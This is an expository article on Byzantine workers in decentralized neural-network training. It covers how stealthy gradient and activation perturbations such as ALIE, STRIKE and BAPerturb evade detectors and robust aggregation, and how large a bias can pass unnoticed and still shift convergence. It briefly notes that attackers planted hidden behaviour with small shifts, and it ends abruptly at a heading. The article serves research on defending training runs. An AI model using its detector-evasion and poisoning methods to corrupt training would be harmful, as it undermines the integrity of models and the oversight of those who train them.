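# How far can undetected small perturbations move a training run? Convergence bounds for stealthy Byzantine updates

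## What is perturbed, and what would "close to the baseline" mean?

Training a large neural network takes more memory and computing time than a single machine has, so developers spread the work over many machines that exchange intermediate results at every step. Usually one company owns all of them. In decentralized training, volunteers or paid strangers supply part of the hardware, so whoever runs the project has to rely on numbers from other people's machines. They can easily catch a machine that sends nonsense, but may miss one whose numbers are slightly off at every step. Research on Byzantine-robust learning studies how much harm such machines can do and how to limit it.

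The comparison that matters is with the baseline run, the training run that would have happened had every machine been honest.

### One training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $\theta$ with $d$ entries. A loss function $F(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ collects the derivatives of the loss, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

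$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass over the whole dataset, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes $g_t$ from a random sample, the mini-batch. This estimate is correct on average but has a random error at each step: $g_t = \nabla F(\theta_t) + \xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ has mean zero and an expected squared length of at most $\sigma^2$. Larger mini-batches reduce this noise. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 training commonly uses about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, about four times the length of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

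Most training runs also use momentum. They step along an exponential moving average (EMA) of the gradients, a running mean that weights recent values more:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, v_{t+1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and independent noise at each step, the averaging cuts the noise variance to about a nineteenth, but it does not reduce an error that points the same way every time.

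### Two ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each worker holds the whole model, computes a parameter gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights) on its share of the batch, and sends it out. The system averages these gradients, and every copy of the model takes the same step. For a GPT-2-like model with 128 million parameters, Avesani and colleagues put each worker's gradient at about 256 megabytes per update.

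Pipeline parallelism is used for models too big for one machine. The developer splits the layers into $p$ stages and gives each stage to a different worker. Each worker sends its stage's output, the activation, to the next worker, which sends back an activation gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. In the same worked example, about 50 megabytes cross each stage boundary in each direction for every mini-batch of 32 sequences, and one update of half a million tokens takes 16 mini-batches. A worker in the middle of the pipeline sends one activation and one gradient per mini-batch, so it has 32 chances per update to send something false, compared with one for a data-parallel worker.

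Large runs combine the two by copying each stage across $R$ workers, which process different data and average their parameter gradients among themselves. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes pipeline-parallel training over slow, scattered connections as well established and cites one public run.

### One batch through three stages

In a toy model with three stages, each stage multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 2$ and $\theta_3 = 1$, the input is 1, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. In the forward pass, worker 1 sends the activation $h_1 = 1$, worker 2 doubles it and sends $h_2 = 2$, and worker 3 outputs 2, which is too high by 1. In the backward pass, worker 3 computes the gradient for its own weight (the error times the activation it received, so 2) and sends back the activation gradient $g_2 = 1$.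 Worker 2 computes a gradient of 1 for its own weight and sends back $g_1 = 2$. Worker 1 then computes a gradient of 2 for its own weight.

Now let worker 2 cheat by 10 percent, in one of three places.

| What worker 2 does | Gradient for $\theta_1$ | for $\theta_2$ | for $\theta_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends activation $h_2 = 2.2$ instead of 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Sends activation gradient $g_1 = 2.2$ instead of 2 | 2.2 | 1 | 2 |
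| Reports its own parameter gradient as 1.1 instead of 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |

The false activation affects every weight in the model, and it does the most damage at worker 3, who is honest. *GPipe* (2018), which describes an open-source pipeline library, states that a stage's backward computation uses both the gradient from the later stage and the stage's own forward result. The damage is greatest at worker 3 because both have grown there. A false activation gradient affects only the stages before the cheating worker's, and a false parameter gradient affects only the cheating worker's own stage.

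I have put the cheat in the middle for a reason that real systems share.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detection system for pipelines, assumes that honest workers hold the first and last stages, because the first handles the users' data and the last computes the loss.

Worker 3 cannot detect the false activation. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that a stage in a single pipeline receives one vector from its predecessor and has nothing to compare it with, so it would have to accept even a vector of zeros. In data parallelism, a server receives $n$ estimates of much the same gradient and can compare them. Adding copies of each pipeline stage also allows some comparison, but the copies process different data, and activations vary with the data more than gradients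 do.

### Byzantine workers and thresholds

A Byzantine worker may send anything to the server. The cause can be malice, but Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, also list broken hardware and poisoned data. Theorists usually assume that such workers know a great deal. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) assumes they know every vector that the others send and the rule the server uses to combine them, because a guarantee against this attacker also covers weaker ones.

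*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) notes that plain averaging fails against a single Byzantine worker. To make the average of $n$ vectors equal any chosen $v$, the attacker sends $n v$ minus the sum of the other vectors. That message will often be very large, and a detector could use its size to flag it.

A detector computes a statistic $\Gamma$ for each incoming vector, typically its distance from a reference such as a median or a running mean, and flags the sender when $\Gamma$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An attacker is stealthy if $\Gamma$ stays at or below $\tau$ for every vector it sends. Stealth depends on the detector, so a different test might expose the same attacker.

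The threshold $\tau$ can't be set close to zero because honest workers compute different gradients. They draw different mini-batches, and their true gradients may also differ because they hold different kinds of data, such as French novels and computer code. If a project checks each of 128 workers once per step and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it will flag more than one honest worker per step on average. Dolatabadi and colleagues aim for a lower rate and widen their thresholds until they reach it. Any workable threshold therefore allows deviations about as large as the differences between honest workers, and an attacker can use that entire margin.

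### Five meanings of "close"

The baseline is random because the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data, so a different seed gives a different model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of small language models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Even runs with the same seed can differ, partly because computers round their sums, which makes the result depend on the order of addition (*MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2019). The distance between an attacked run and a baseline run therefore means little unless we know how far apart two honest runs would be.

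"Close to the baseline" can then mean at least five things.

1. Small gradient: the attacked run reaches parameters where $\|\nabla F(\theta)\|$ is near zero, a neighbourhood of what mathematicians call a stationary point.
2. Similar loss: $F$ takes nearly the same value at the end of both runs.
3. Nearby parameters: the distance $\|\theta_{\text{attacked}} - \theta_{\text{baseline}}\|$ is small.
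4. Similar distribution over final models: across many seeds, attacked runs produce each kind of model about as often as honest runs do.
5. Same behaviour: both models give the same output on every input, including inputs that no test set contains.

A model with two weights shows that several of these notions of closeness can disagree. Suppose it outputs $abx$ for an input $x$ and the correct output is $x$, so the loss on inputs of size 1 is $F(a,b) = (ab-1)^2$. The gradient is zero both at $a = b = 0$, where the loss is 1, and at $a = b = 1$, where the loss is 0, so a small gradient does not determine the loss. The point $a = b = -1$ gives the same output as $a = b = 1$ on every input but lies almost three units away, so identical behaviour does not require nearby parameters.

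Nearby parameters also don't guarantee a similar loss. At $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ the loss is again 0, but increasing $b$ by 0.1 raises the loss to 1. The same change from $a = b = 1$ raises it to only 0.01. How much a move of a given size changes the loss depends on how sharply the loss curves at that point.

A model's behaviour can differ from the baseline's with little change in average loss, most easily on rare inputs. Suppose a phrase appears in one training document in a million, and a model's loss on those documents is 20 while the baseline's is 3. This raises the average loss by 0.000017, several hundred times less than the seed-to-seed variation above. A milder version of this occurs in honest runs, where two models with equal test accuracy can disagree about a particular test input, as *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024)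 illustrates.

An attack can change the distribution over final models without making any single model look unusual. Suppose a mail filter learns to spot urgent messages, and every urgent message in its training data carries both a red flag and the word "now". The filter can rely on either cue and reach the same loss. If half of honest runs settle on the flag and half on the word, an attacker who pushes every run towards the flag produces models that each look ordinary. Comparing one attacked run with one honest run could not reveal the attack, because only the frequencies have changed. Conversely, a disturbance may switch a particular run from the word to the flag, as a new seed might have done, without changing the frequencies.

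Two standard assumptions, which Ruan and colleagues state in full, rule out some of these cases. A loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters. It satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some $\mu > 0$,

$$\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\bigl(F(\theta) - F^*\bigr)$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest value the loss can approach. Under PL a small gradient does imply a nearly optimal loss. The two-weight model violates the condition at $a = b = 0$, where the left side is 0 and the right side is not, and nobody should take it for granted in a deep network. Even where PL holds together with smoothness, it only places the run near *some* minimum. The baseline may have gone to another one.

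### The argument in four links

The case for trusting a run whose detector stayed quiet has the form of a chain.

1. No alarm means a small signal change. If $\Gamma \le \tau$ for a vector, the attacker moved that vector by at most some length $\varepsilon$.
2. A small signal change means a small gradient error. The gradient that updates the model is then wrong by at most $\zeta$.
3. A small gradient error means convergence near a stationary point. Over a long run the average squared gradient falls to an error floor, a level that further training does not lower, set by $\zeta^2$ and the mini-batch noise.
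4. Convergence near a stationary point means closeness to the baseline.

Whether an undetected change must be small depends on what the detector measures, since two very different vectors can be the same distance from a reference. Getting from $\varepsilon$ to $\zeta$ is nearly trivial in data parallelism with plain averaging, because if a fraction $\gamma$ of the workers each shift their vector by at most $\varepsilon$, the average shifts by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. In a pipeline, $\zeta$ also depends on the network through which the change propagates. In the toy model, worker 2's false activation was off by 0.2, and the full gradient moved by about 0.78, nearly four times as far.

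Optimization theory covers convergence under a bounded gradient error, but it establishes only the first of the five meanings, a small gradient. The other four depend on the final link, which is easy to miss. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, state a theorem about a neighbourhood of a stationary point, then describe it as a limit on how far the attacked solution can deviate from the optimal one. The data-parallel literature has a further gap. Ruan and colleagues measure success by the average loss of the honest workers alone, whereas the baseline run would also have learned from any data the Byzantine workers held, had they been honest. The two objectives coincide if all workers draw from one common dataset, but differ if, for example, only a Byzantine worker had French novels.

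## How large a change can pass a detector unnoticed?

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far an attacker can shift its updates within the spread of honest workers' updates without standing out. Researchers had mostly assumed until then that an attacker needed large changes to do real damage. The paper's attack, ALIE, makes a small change to every coordinate at every step.

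### Hiding inside the honest spread

In each coordinate $j$, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest workers' values, then all send the same value, $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$. They can estimate both from honest gradients computed on their own data, so they don't need to see anyone else's data.

The size of $z$ comes from counting votes. Suppose the server takes the median in each coordinate, and 12 of its 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need $s = 14$ honest workers whose values lie even farther out than theirs. The median then falls on the attackers' number. If honest values follow a normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of that distribution below $z$, the largest suitable $z$ satisfies

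$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-b-s}{n-b} = \frac{50-12-14}{50-12} = \frac{24}{38} \approx 0.63$$

which gives $z \approx 0.34$, a third of a standard deviation. With 24 attackers instead of 12, they need only 2 honest workers on their side, and $z$ rises to about 1.43.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) restates the formula in this form. The preprint of the ALIE paper divided by all 50 workers rather than the 38 honest ones, which gives 0.58 for the same case. Even 0.34 slightly overstates what the attacker can achieve. On average, 14 honest workers lie farther out than that value, so in roughly half of the coordinates fewer than 14 do, and the median falls short of the attackers' value.

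### Why distance does not expose the attack

If a model has $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters and the honest noise is independent across coordinates with standard deviation 1, an honest worker's noise has length about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$. An attack that shifts every coordinate by 0.3 has length $0.3 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 300$. The attackers are therefore less than a third as far from the mean as the honest workers, and a distance threshold low enough to flag the attackers would also flag every honest worker.

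A server could look for vectors that are suspiciously close to the mean, since honest distances in this example hardly vary from 1,000. But an attacker can add random noise of length 954 to its message, which raises its distance from the mean to 1,000 and leaves the shift in place.

Some aggregation rules favour the attackers' vectors over honest ones. Krum, a rule from 2017, scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-b-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the vector with the lowest score. With 50 workers and 12 attackers, each score sums 36 squared distances. The squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2 million, because each contributes its own noise. It is only 1.09 million between an attacker's vector and an honest one, and zero between two attackers' vectors. An attacker scores about 27 million and an honest worker about 61 million, so Krum selects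 an attacker's vector. It would still do so for shifts up to about 1.37 per coordinate, four times what the median formula allows.

The same attack moves the aggregate by the full 300 under Krum but by only $0.24 \times 300 = 72$ under plain averaging, because twelve of the fifty updates being averaged come from attackers.

### The experiments of 2019

Baruch and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with 51 workers. One had about 80,000 parameters and read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and the other had about a million and sorted photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). They first measured how much damage a shift does when every worker applies it and the server simply averages their updates.

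| Shift in standard deviations | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

The attack does more damage on CIFAR-10, the harder task. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to greater variation among honest workers' gradients, which makes a shift of one standard deviation larger relative to the gradient.

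Baruch and colleagues then gave the attackers 20 percent of the workers on CIFAR-10, with a shift of 1. Accuracy fell by 28 percent under plain averaging, 45 percent under a trimmed mean (which averages the values closest to the median in each coordinate), 52 percent under Bulyan and 66 percent under Krum. Even with only 5 percent of the workers, the attack reduced Krum's accuracy by a third. Plain averaging did best, as the dilution above would suggest, but it still fails against a single crude attacker. They propose assigning one Byzantine worker to that crude attack, in case the server uses averaging, and the others to the subtle attack.

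Baruch and colleagues added CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, in the NeurIPS version of their paper. They report that fewer than 25 percent of the workers, acting together, cut accuracy by half on all three datasets. They also planted hidden behaviour with shifts of only 0.2.

The damaging shifts in these convergence experiments were 1 and 1.5, three to four times the maximum of about 0.36 at which, by the vote-count formula, 12 attackers among 51 stay hidden. Krum failed at 1 because it favours identical vectors. On MNIST it also did worst at 1.5, slightly past the limit of 1.37, perhaps because real gradient noise is less even than in the calculation. *FedSECA* (2024), which tests a defence for settings where a few institutions train together, reports that the $z$ computed from the number of clients was ineffective there, and its experiments use a hand-picked value of 1 or more. A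 shift of the size given by the formula is well hidden, but there is little evidence that it does serious harm.

Later defences also did better than those of 2019. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reran this kind of attack, including a case with 24 Byzantine workers out of 50 and a shift of about 1.5. It reported that a defence that used information from earlier steps recovered full accuracy.

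### One enormous coordinate

An attacker can also put the same distance into a single coordinate. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) observes that the distance between two vectors does not reveal whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or hugely in one. Its attacker takes the mean of the honest gradients and increases one coordinate as far as possible while the server's rule still selects the vector.

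In the example with 50 workers, Krum tolerates a squared displacement of about 1.88 million. An attacker can use this to shift every coordinate by 1.37, or to shift a single coordinate by 1,371, even though honest workers rarely differ from the mean by more than 3 in that coordinate. The largest possible shift in a single coordinate grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so in a model with a hundred times as many parameters, the attacker can shift any one of them ten times as far. It also grows with the number of attackers, because identical vectors lower one another's Krum scores.

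El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on networks of the same two sizes that the ALIE paper later used. On MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, they attacked for the first 50 passes over the data and then stopped. Krum, and a rule that picks the vector with the smallest total distance to the others, still had poor models 950 passes later. On CIFAR-10 they attacked throughout training, and Krum lost 33 percent of its accuracy while the other rule produced nothing useful. A third rule, which averages the most tightly packed group of $n-b$ vectors, resisted the attack much better, but it has to examine every possible group of that size. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, one update would take more than five months at a billion groups per second.

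Krum comes with a proof of convergence, and El Mhamdi and colleagues do not dispute it. Training did converge, but to a bad model.

The proposed remedy, Bulyan, needs $n \ge 4b+3$ workers, or 51 for 12 attackers. It runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to collect $n-2b = 27$ vectors, then averages the $n-4b = 3$ values closest to their median in each coordinate. This excludes a value of 1,371 in a coordinate where all the other workers' values are within 3 of the mean. With 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, Bulyan reached the accuracy of an unattacked average on both datasets. Its computation grows with $n^2 d$, compared with $nd$ for averaging, and it needs moderately large batches to learn as fast as averaging does.

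El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of Bulyan's output stays, in expectation, within $O(\sigma/\sqrt{d})$ of any honest worker's value. This bound doesn't necessarily shrink as the model grows, because $\sigma$ measures the noise of the whole gradient vector. In the example, $\sigma$ and $\sqrt{d}$ are both 1,000, so the bound is about 1, the size of an ordinary honest deviation. Bulyan removes the spike in one coordinate but still permits a deviation of normal size in all million coordinates at once, which ALIE exploits.

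Bulyan lets ALIE hide a larger shift. If all 12 attackers pass the first stage, which Krum's scoring makes likely, they make up 12 of the remaining 27 workers. They then need only 2 of the 15 honest workers to lie farther out than they do, so $\Phi(z) = 13/15$ and $z \approx 1.1$, three times the shift they could hide among all 51.

### Tests that look along directions

ALIE is inconspicuous in any one coordinate and in total length, but all its attackers shift their vectors in the same direction. If we project every vector onto that direction, the honest workers are within a few units of their mean, while the attackers are 300 units away from it.

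The server doesn't know this direction in advance. A spectral filter looks for it by computing the direction along which the received vectors vary the most. It removes or down-weights the vectors that lie farthest out along that direction and repeats the search until no direction has a variance above some multiple $C$ of the honest variance. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vectors is displaced by $\Delta$, they add $\gamma(1-\gamma)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$. With an honest variance of 1, attackers who survive the filter must therefore satisfy

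$$\gamma(1-\gamma)\|\Delta\|^2 \le C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{C\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

The right-hand side limits how far they can move the average. For $\gamma = 0.24$ and $C = 4$ it is about 1.1, compared with the 72 that ALIE achieved against plain averaging. The number of parameters does not appear in this limit, and statisticians working on robust mean estimation call such an error dimension-free. Liu, Huang and colleagues point out in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* that most robust methods for distributed training lack this property.

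The derivation assumes that the server can measure the honest variance in every direction, which takes roughly as many vectors as coordinates. With 50 vectors and a million coordinates, each honest vector is nearly orthogonal to the others. Along its direction the sample variance is about $1{,}000^2/50 = 20{,}000$, not 1, so a filter with $C = 4$ would reject every worker. ALIE with a shift of 0.3 raises the largest variance only to about 21,200, as would one honest worker whose noise vector is 3 percent longer than the others'.

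The dimension-free bound does not apply to a project with dozens of workers and a large model. Directional tests still detect larger coordinated shifts, because the variance grows with the square of the displacement.

### When honest workers do not form one cloud

The calculations above assume that honest gradients are distributed symmetrically around their mean. If workers hold different kinds of data, the distribution can be skewed. Suppose ten honest workers each report a single number. Seven train on novels and report 1, and three train on computer code and report 11, so the honest mean is 4. Three attackers join and also report 1. A server designed to tolerate up to 3 Byzantine workers among 13 keeps the ten values closest together. It discards the three code workers' values and gets 1 instead of 4, even though every attacker sent the same value as seven of the honest workers.

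Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that honest gradients formed lopsided clouds of this kind when they split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients. Their attack, STRIKE, looks for the dense part of the cloud in the direction from the honest gradients' mean to their coordinate-wise median, since the median usually lies on the crowded side. It picks the $n-2b$ honest gradients farthest in that direction. It then places the $b$ Byzantine gradients at the centre of this group and moves them away from the mean of all the honest gradients, as far as it can without putting them farther from any member of the group than the group's two most distant members are from each other. The group and the attackers together number $n-b$, as many as the server expects to be honest, and the other $b$ honest workers look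 like the outliers.

On CIFAR-10, STRIKE produced lower average accuracy than any of six earlier attacks, including ALIE, against each of seven defences. Its lead over the strongest earlier attack was 8.4 percentage points against one defence (38.3 percent accuracy instead of 46.7) and 0.3 points against another. Several leads were within the variation between runs. The gap was wider on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy with a variant of Krum that averages several vectors fell to 27 percent, compared with 53 percent under the strongest earlier attack.

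DnC, a spectral filter, resisted STRIKE best on CIFAR-10, with 59 percent accuracy. It did badly on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer. Liu and colleagues report that STRIKE improved on the best earlier attack by 57.84 percent on that dataset when 20 percent of clients were Byzantine. A directional test is of little use when honest workers differ strongly along a few directions.

STRIKE requires knowledge of the honest gradients. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes BAPerturb, an attack for large groups of devices in which the attackers use only their own gradients and what the server broadcasts. They take the previous round's global update as the centre of the honest updates and adapt to the kind of boundary the server draws around it. If the server excludes everything outside the boundary, the attackers choose an update that points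 in nearly the same direction as the centre but lies at least a set distance away. If the server instead gives suspicious updates less weight, they choose an update that would receive a middling weight. In both cases they then flip the signs of some coordinates, while keeping the angle to the centre small enough to pass.

Zhao and colleagues tested BAPerturb on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against 13 aggregation rules and concluded that it seriously threatens current defences. They define the success rate as 1 minus the attacked model's accuracy, which makes the attack look stronger than it is on hard tasks. The CIFAR-10 network in the ALIE experiments reached only 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack, so it would give a "success rate" of 40.4 percent with no attacker present. A better measure is the drop in accuracy from an unattacked run with the same aggregation rule.

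Zhao and colleagues also observe that ALIE has little effect in large groups of devices. The server samples only some of the devices in each round, so it often leaves out the attackers.

### Checking by doing the work again

The tests so far, like those in SENTINEL, compare workers that process different data. If two machines process the same batch with the same parameters, honest results differ only by rounding error, so the threshold can be that small.

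The simplest version gives each piece of work to several workers and takes the majority's answer. Falsifying a piece has no effect when most of the workers assigned to it are honest, so the simulated attackers in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) distort only the pieces where they outnumber honest workers. Full protection against 12 colluding workers takes 25 copies of each piece. With three copies assigned at random among 50 workers, the 12 attackers hold a majority on about 14 percent of the pieces, down from 24 percent when each piece goes to one worker, but training takes three times as much computation.

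In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE, 2019), a reviewer objected that the paper had overlooked DRACO, a defence of this family whose guarantee assumes nothing about what the Byzantine workers send. The objection is sound, since a shift within the spread of honest updates is useless when the server can determine the correct answer. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025) treats a mixed arrangement in which the coordinating machine also computes some of the pieces.

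Refereed delegation doesn't need a majority, because one honest worker out of two is enough to expose the other. Both workers carry out the same computation and send the referee a short fingerprint of their state after each step. If the final fingerprints match, the referee accepts the result. If they differ, the referee finds the first step where the workers disagree by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run of 100,000 steps. It then searches within that step in the same way until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation.

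Verde, a system from 2025, applies this procedure to machine learning. It requires at least twice the training work, and the workers must store enough intermediate states to settle a dispute. Verde reduces the allowance to zero by requiring the workers' results to match bit for bit. To make this possible, its software fixes the order of the operations on every machine, which slows the computation somewhat.

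A project can avoid most of the recomputation by checking steps at random. If it recomputes 1 percent of a worker's steps and tolerates no discrepancy, a worker that cheats at 500 steps goes undetected with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. Random checks work well against attacks like ALIE, which need many repetitions, but they will usually miss a worker that cheats only once.

Tolerance-aware checking leaves the hardware unchanged and accepts any result within a bound on the rounding error, which can be derived from theory or measured. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation has a relative error of at most about 0.00000006. When a machine adds 4,096 numbers of similar size, the errors could add up to 0.00024 of the total in the worst case, but they mostly cancel and typically come to about 0.000004. A checker that uses the worst-case bound never flags an honest machine, but it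 lets an attacker introduce an error about 60 times the usual size. A checker that uses measured tolerances is stricter, but it may flag honest workers whose hardware the project never measured.

Even the loose bound is far smaller than a statistical threshold. A relative tolerance of 0.00024 permits a change of length 0.24 in a gradient of length 1,000, while ALIE's shift had length 300. The 16-bit formats common in training are coarser. In bfloat16, for example, a single rounding can change a number by 0.4 percent, which would permit a change of length 4 before any errors build up.

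An attacker can still choose the direction of its error within the tolerance and keep it the same at every step, whereas the direction of honest rounding errors mostly varies. Recomputation also checks only the arithmetic. If a worker supplies its own training text, a second machine that processes the same text will reproduce a poisoned gradient exactly.

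## What does a gradient error of bounded size do to gradient descent?

Whichever check a project uses, an attacker keeps some allowance. Suppose the gradient that updates the model is therefore wrong by up to $\zeta$:

$$g_t = \nabla F(\theta_t) + e_t, \qquad \|e_t\| \le \zeta$$

The attacker may choose a new error $e_t$ at each step. A short derivation bounds the effect of these errors on the gradient and, under a stronger assumption, on the loss.

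### The bound, line by line

Leave out mini-batch noise for now. If $F$ is $L$-smooth, then after one step

$$F(\theta_{t+1}) \le F(\theta_t) - \eta\,\langle \nabla F(\theta_t), g_t\rangle + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\|g_t\|^2$$

The inner product $\langle a, b\rangle$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, so it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The middle term is the progress the step would make if the slope stayed constant. The last term accounts for changes in the slope during the step.

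If $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, the last term is at most $\frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2$. Since $e_t = g_t - \nabla F(\theta_t)$, multiplying out $\|e_t\|^2$ and rearranging gives

$$-\langle \nabla F(\theta_t), g_t\rangle + \tfrac12\|g_t\|^2 = \tfrac12\|e_t\|^2 - \tfrac12\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2$$

and therefore

$$F(\theta_{t+1}) \le F(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 - \|e_t\|^2\right)$$

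The loss is certain to fall as long as the gradient is longer than the error. Over the whole run it cannot fall by more than $F(\theta_0) - F^*$, so adding up $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(F(\theta_0)-F^*)}{\eta T} + \zeta^2$$

With an initial excess loss of 8, a step size of 0.1 and an error of 0.1, the first term is $160/T$, which equals the floor $\zeta^2 = 0.01$ after 16,000 steps. Doubling the run to 32,000 steps lowers the bound from 0.02 to 0.015, but further training cannot lower it below 0.01. The bound applies to the average over the run, so the final model may have a larger gradient.

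Under the PL condition, $\|\nabla F\|^2$ is at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss. Substituting that into the one-step inequality gives

$$F(\theta_{t+1}) - F^* \le (1-\eta\mu)\,(F(\theta_t)-F^*) + \frac{\eta}{2}\zeta^2$$

Each step removes a fraction $\eta\mu$ of the excess loss and adds at most $\eta\zeta^2/2$. The two balance when the excess loss is $\zeta^2/(2\mu)$, so it settles at or below that level.

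*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) derives both bounds with mini-batch noise included. The noise adds $\eta L\sigma^2$ to the bound on the average squared gradient. The paper assumes that the error depends only on the current parameters, but a Byzantine worker may also see the honest workers' noise and match its error to that noise. By the same algebra, this matching adds at most $2\eta L\zeta\sigma$ to the bound.

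### Where the run comes to rest

Neither floor can be lowered, as an example with a single parameter shows. If the loss is $f(x) = \mu x^2/2$ and the attacker adds $\zeta$ to the gradient at every step, the update stops when $\mu x + \zeta = 0$, at $x = -\zeta/\mu$ instead of 0. The squared gradient of $f$ there is $\zeta^2$ and the excess loss is $\zeta^2/(2\mu)$, which exactly equal the two floors.

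How far the resting point moves depends on the curvature $\mu$. With an error of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1:

| Curvature | Shift of the resting point | Excess loss there | Steps to cover 63% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.05 | about 10,000 |

The gradient at the resting point has length 0.01 in every row, but the shift in the last row is a thousand times the shift in the first. An attacker with a limited error therefore moves the resting point farthest by pushing along the flattest direction it can find. This takes many steps, and a run of 1,000 would cover only about a tenth of the distance in the last row.

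Where the loss has no curvature, the drift may never stop. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss that is bowl-shaped near its minimum and rises in a straight line with slope 1 farther out. If the attacker subtracts 2 from every gradient, a run that starts on the right-hand slope computes $-1$ instead of $+1$ and climbs forever, whatever the step size. The loss grows without limit, yet the gradient bound still holds because the true gradient never exceeds 1 and the floor is 4. The PL condition rules this example out because it requires the slope to steepen as the loss rises.

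### Why a smaller step size removes noise but not bias

Halving the step size halves the noise term $\eta L\sigma^2$ but does not change $\zeta^2$, because a steady bias does not cancel over many steps. The noise term shrinks because a run with smaller steps needs more of them to cover the same distance, so it averages over more mini-batches and their errors cancel more completely.

In the earlier example with 50 workers and a million parameters, the noise in an average of 50 honest vectors has length $1{,}000/\sqrt{50} \approx 141$, about twice the 72 by which the attack shifts the average. Over 100 steps, the noise adds up to only about 1,410, while the shifts add up to 7,200.

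Ajalloeian and Stich ran gradient descent on a least-squares problem with ten parameters and a step size of 0.01. They added a constant error of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, with and without random noise of variance 1. The error of 0.001 affected the final accuracy only when there was no noise, because the noise term was otherwise much larger. But many training schedules lower the step size towards the end, and a bias that was masked by the noise then makes up a growing share of the remaining error.

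Nesterov's momentum does not help either. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) derives a bound whose last term no choice of step size or momentum parameter can reduce.

Rounding errors show the same contrast without any attacker. Rounding each number to the nearest available value can introduce a systematic error, and according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), this error is particularly harmful in gradients, where it accumulates from step to step. The paper's remedy is to add a random offset before rounding, which turns the bias into noise. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces failed training runs to 16-bit additions whose rounding errors tended to have the same sign.

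Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, came close to a direct comparison with a baseline run. They trained a small network twice from the same starting point on the same batches in the same order, once in 32-bit arithmetic and once in a low-precision format. Every format was stable at step sizes up to about 0.0001. At 0.0005, two of the 32-bit runs and six of the 8-bit runs became unstable. Su and colleagues attribute the extra failures to systematic gradient bias, much of it from a few groups of weights so similar that rounding merged them into one value. Smaller steps helped prevent runaway divergence here, which is a different failure from the error floor.

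### Errors that shrink with the gradient

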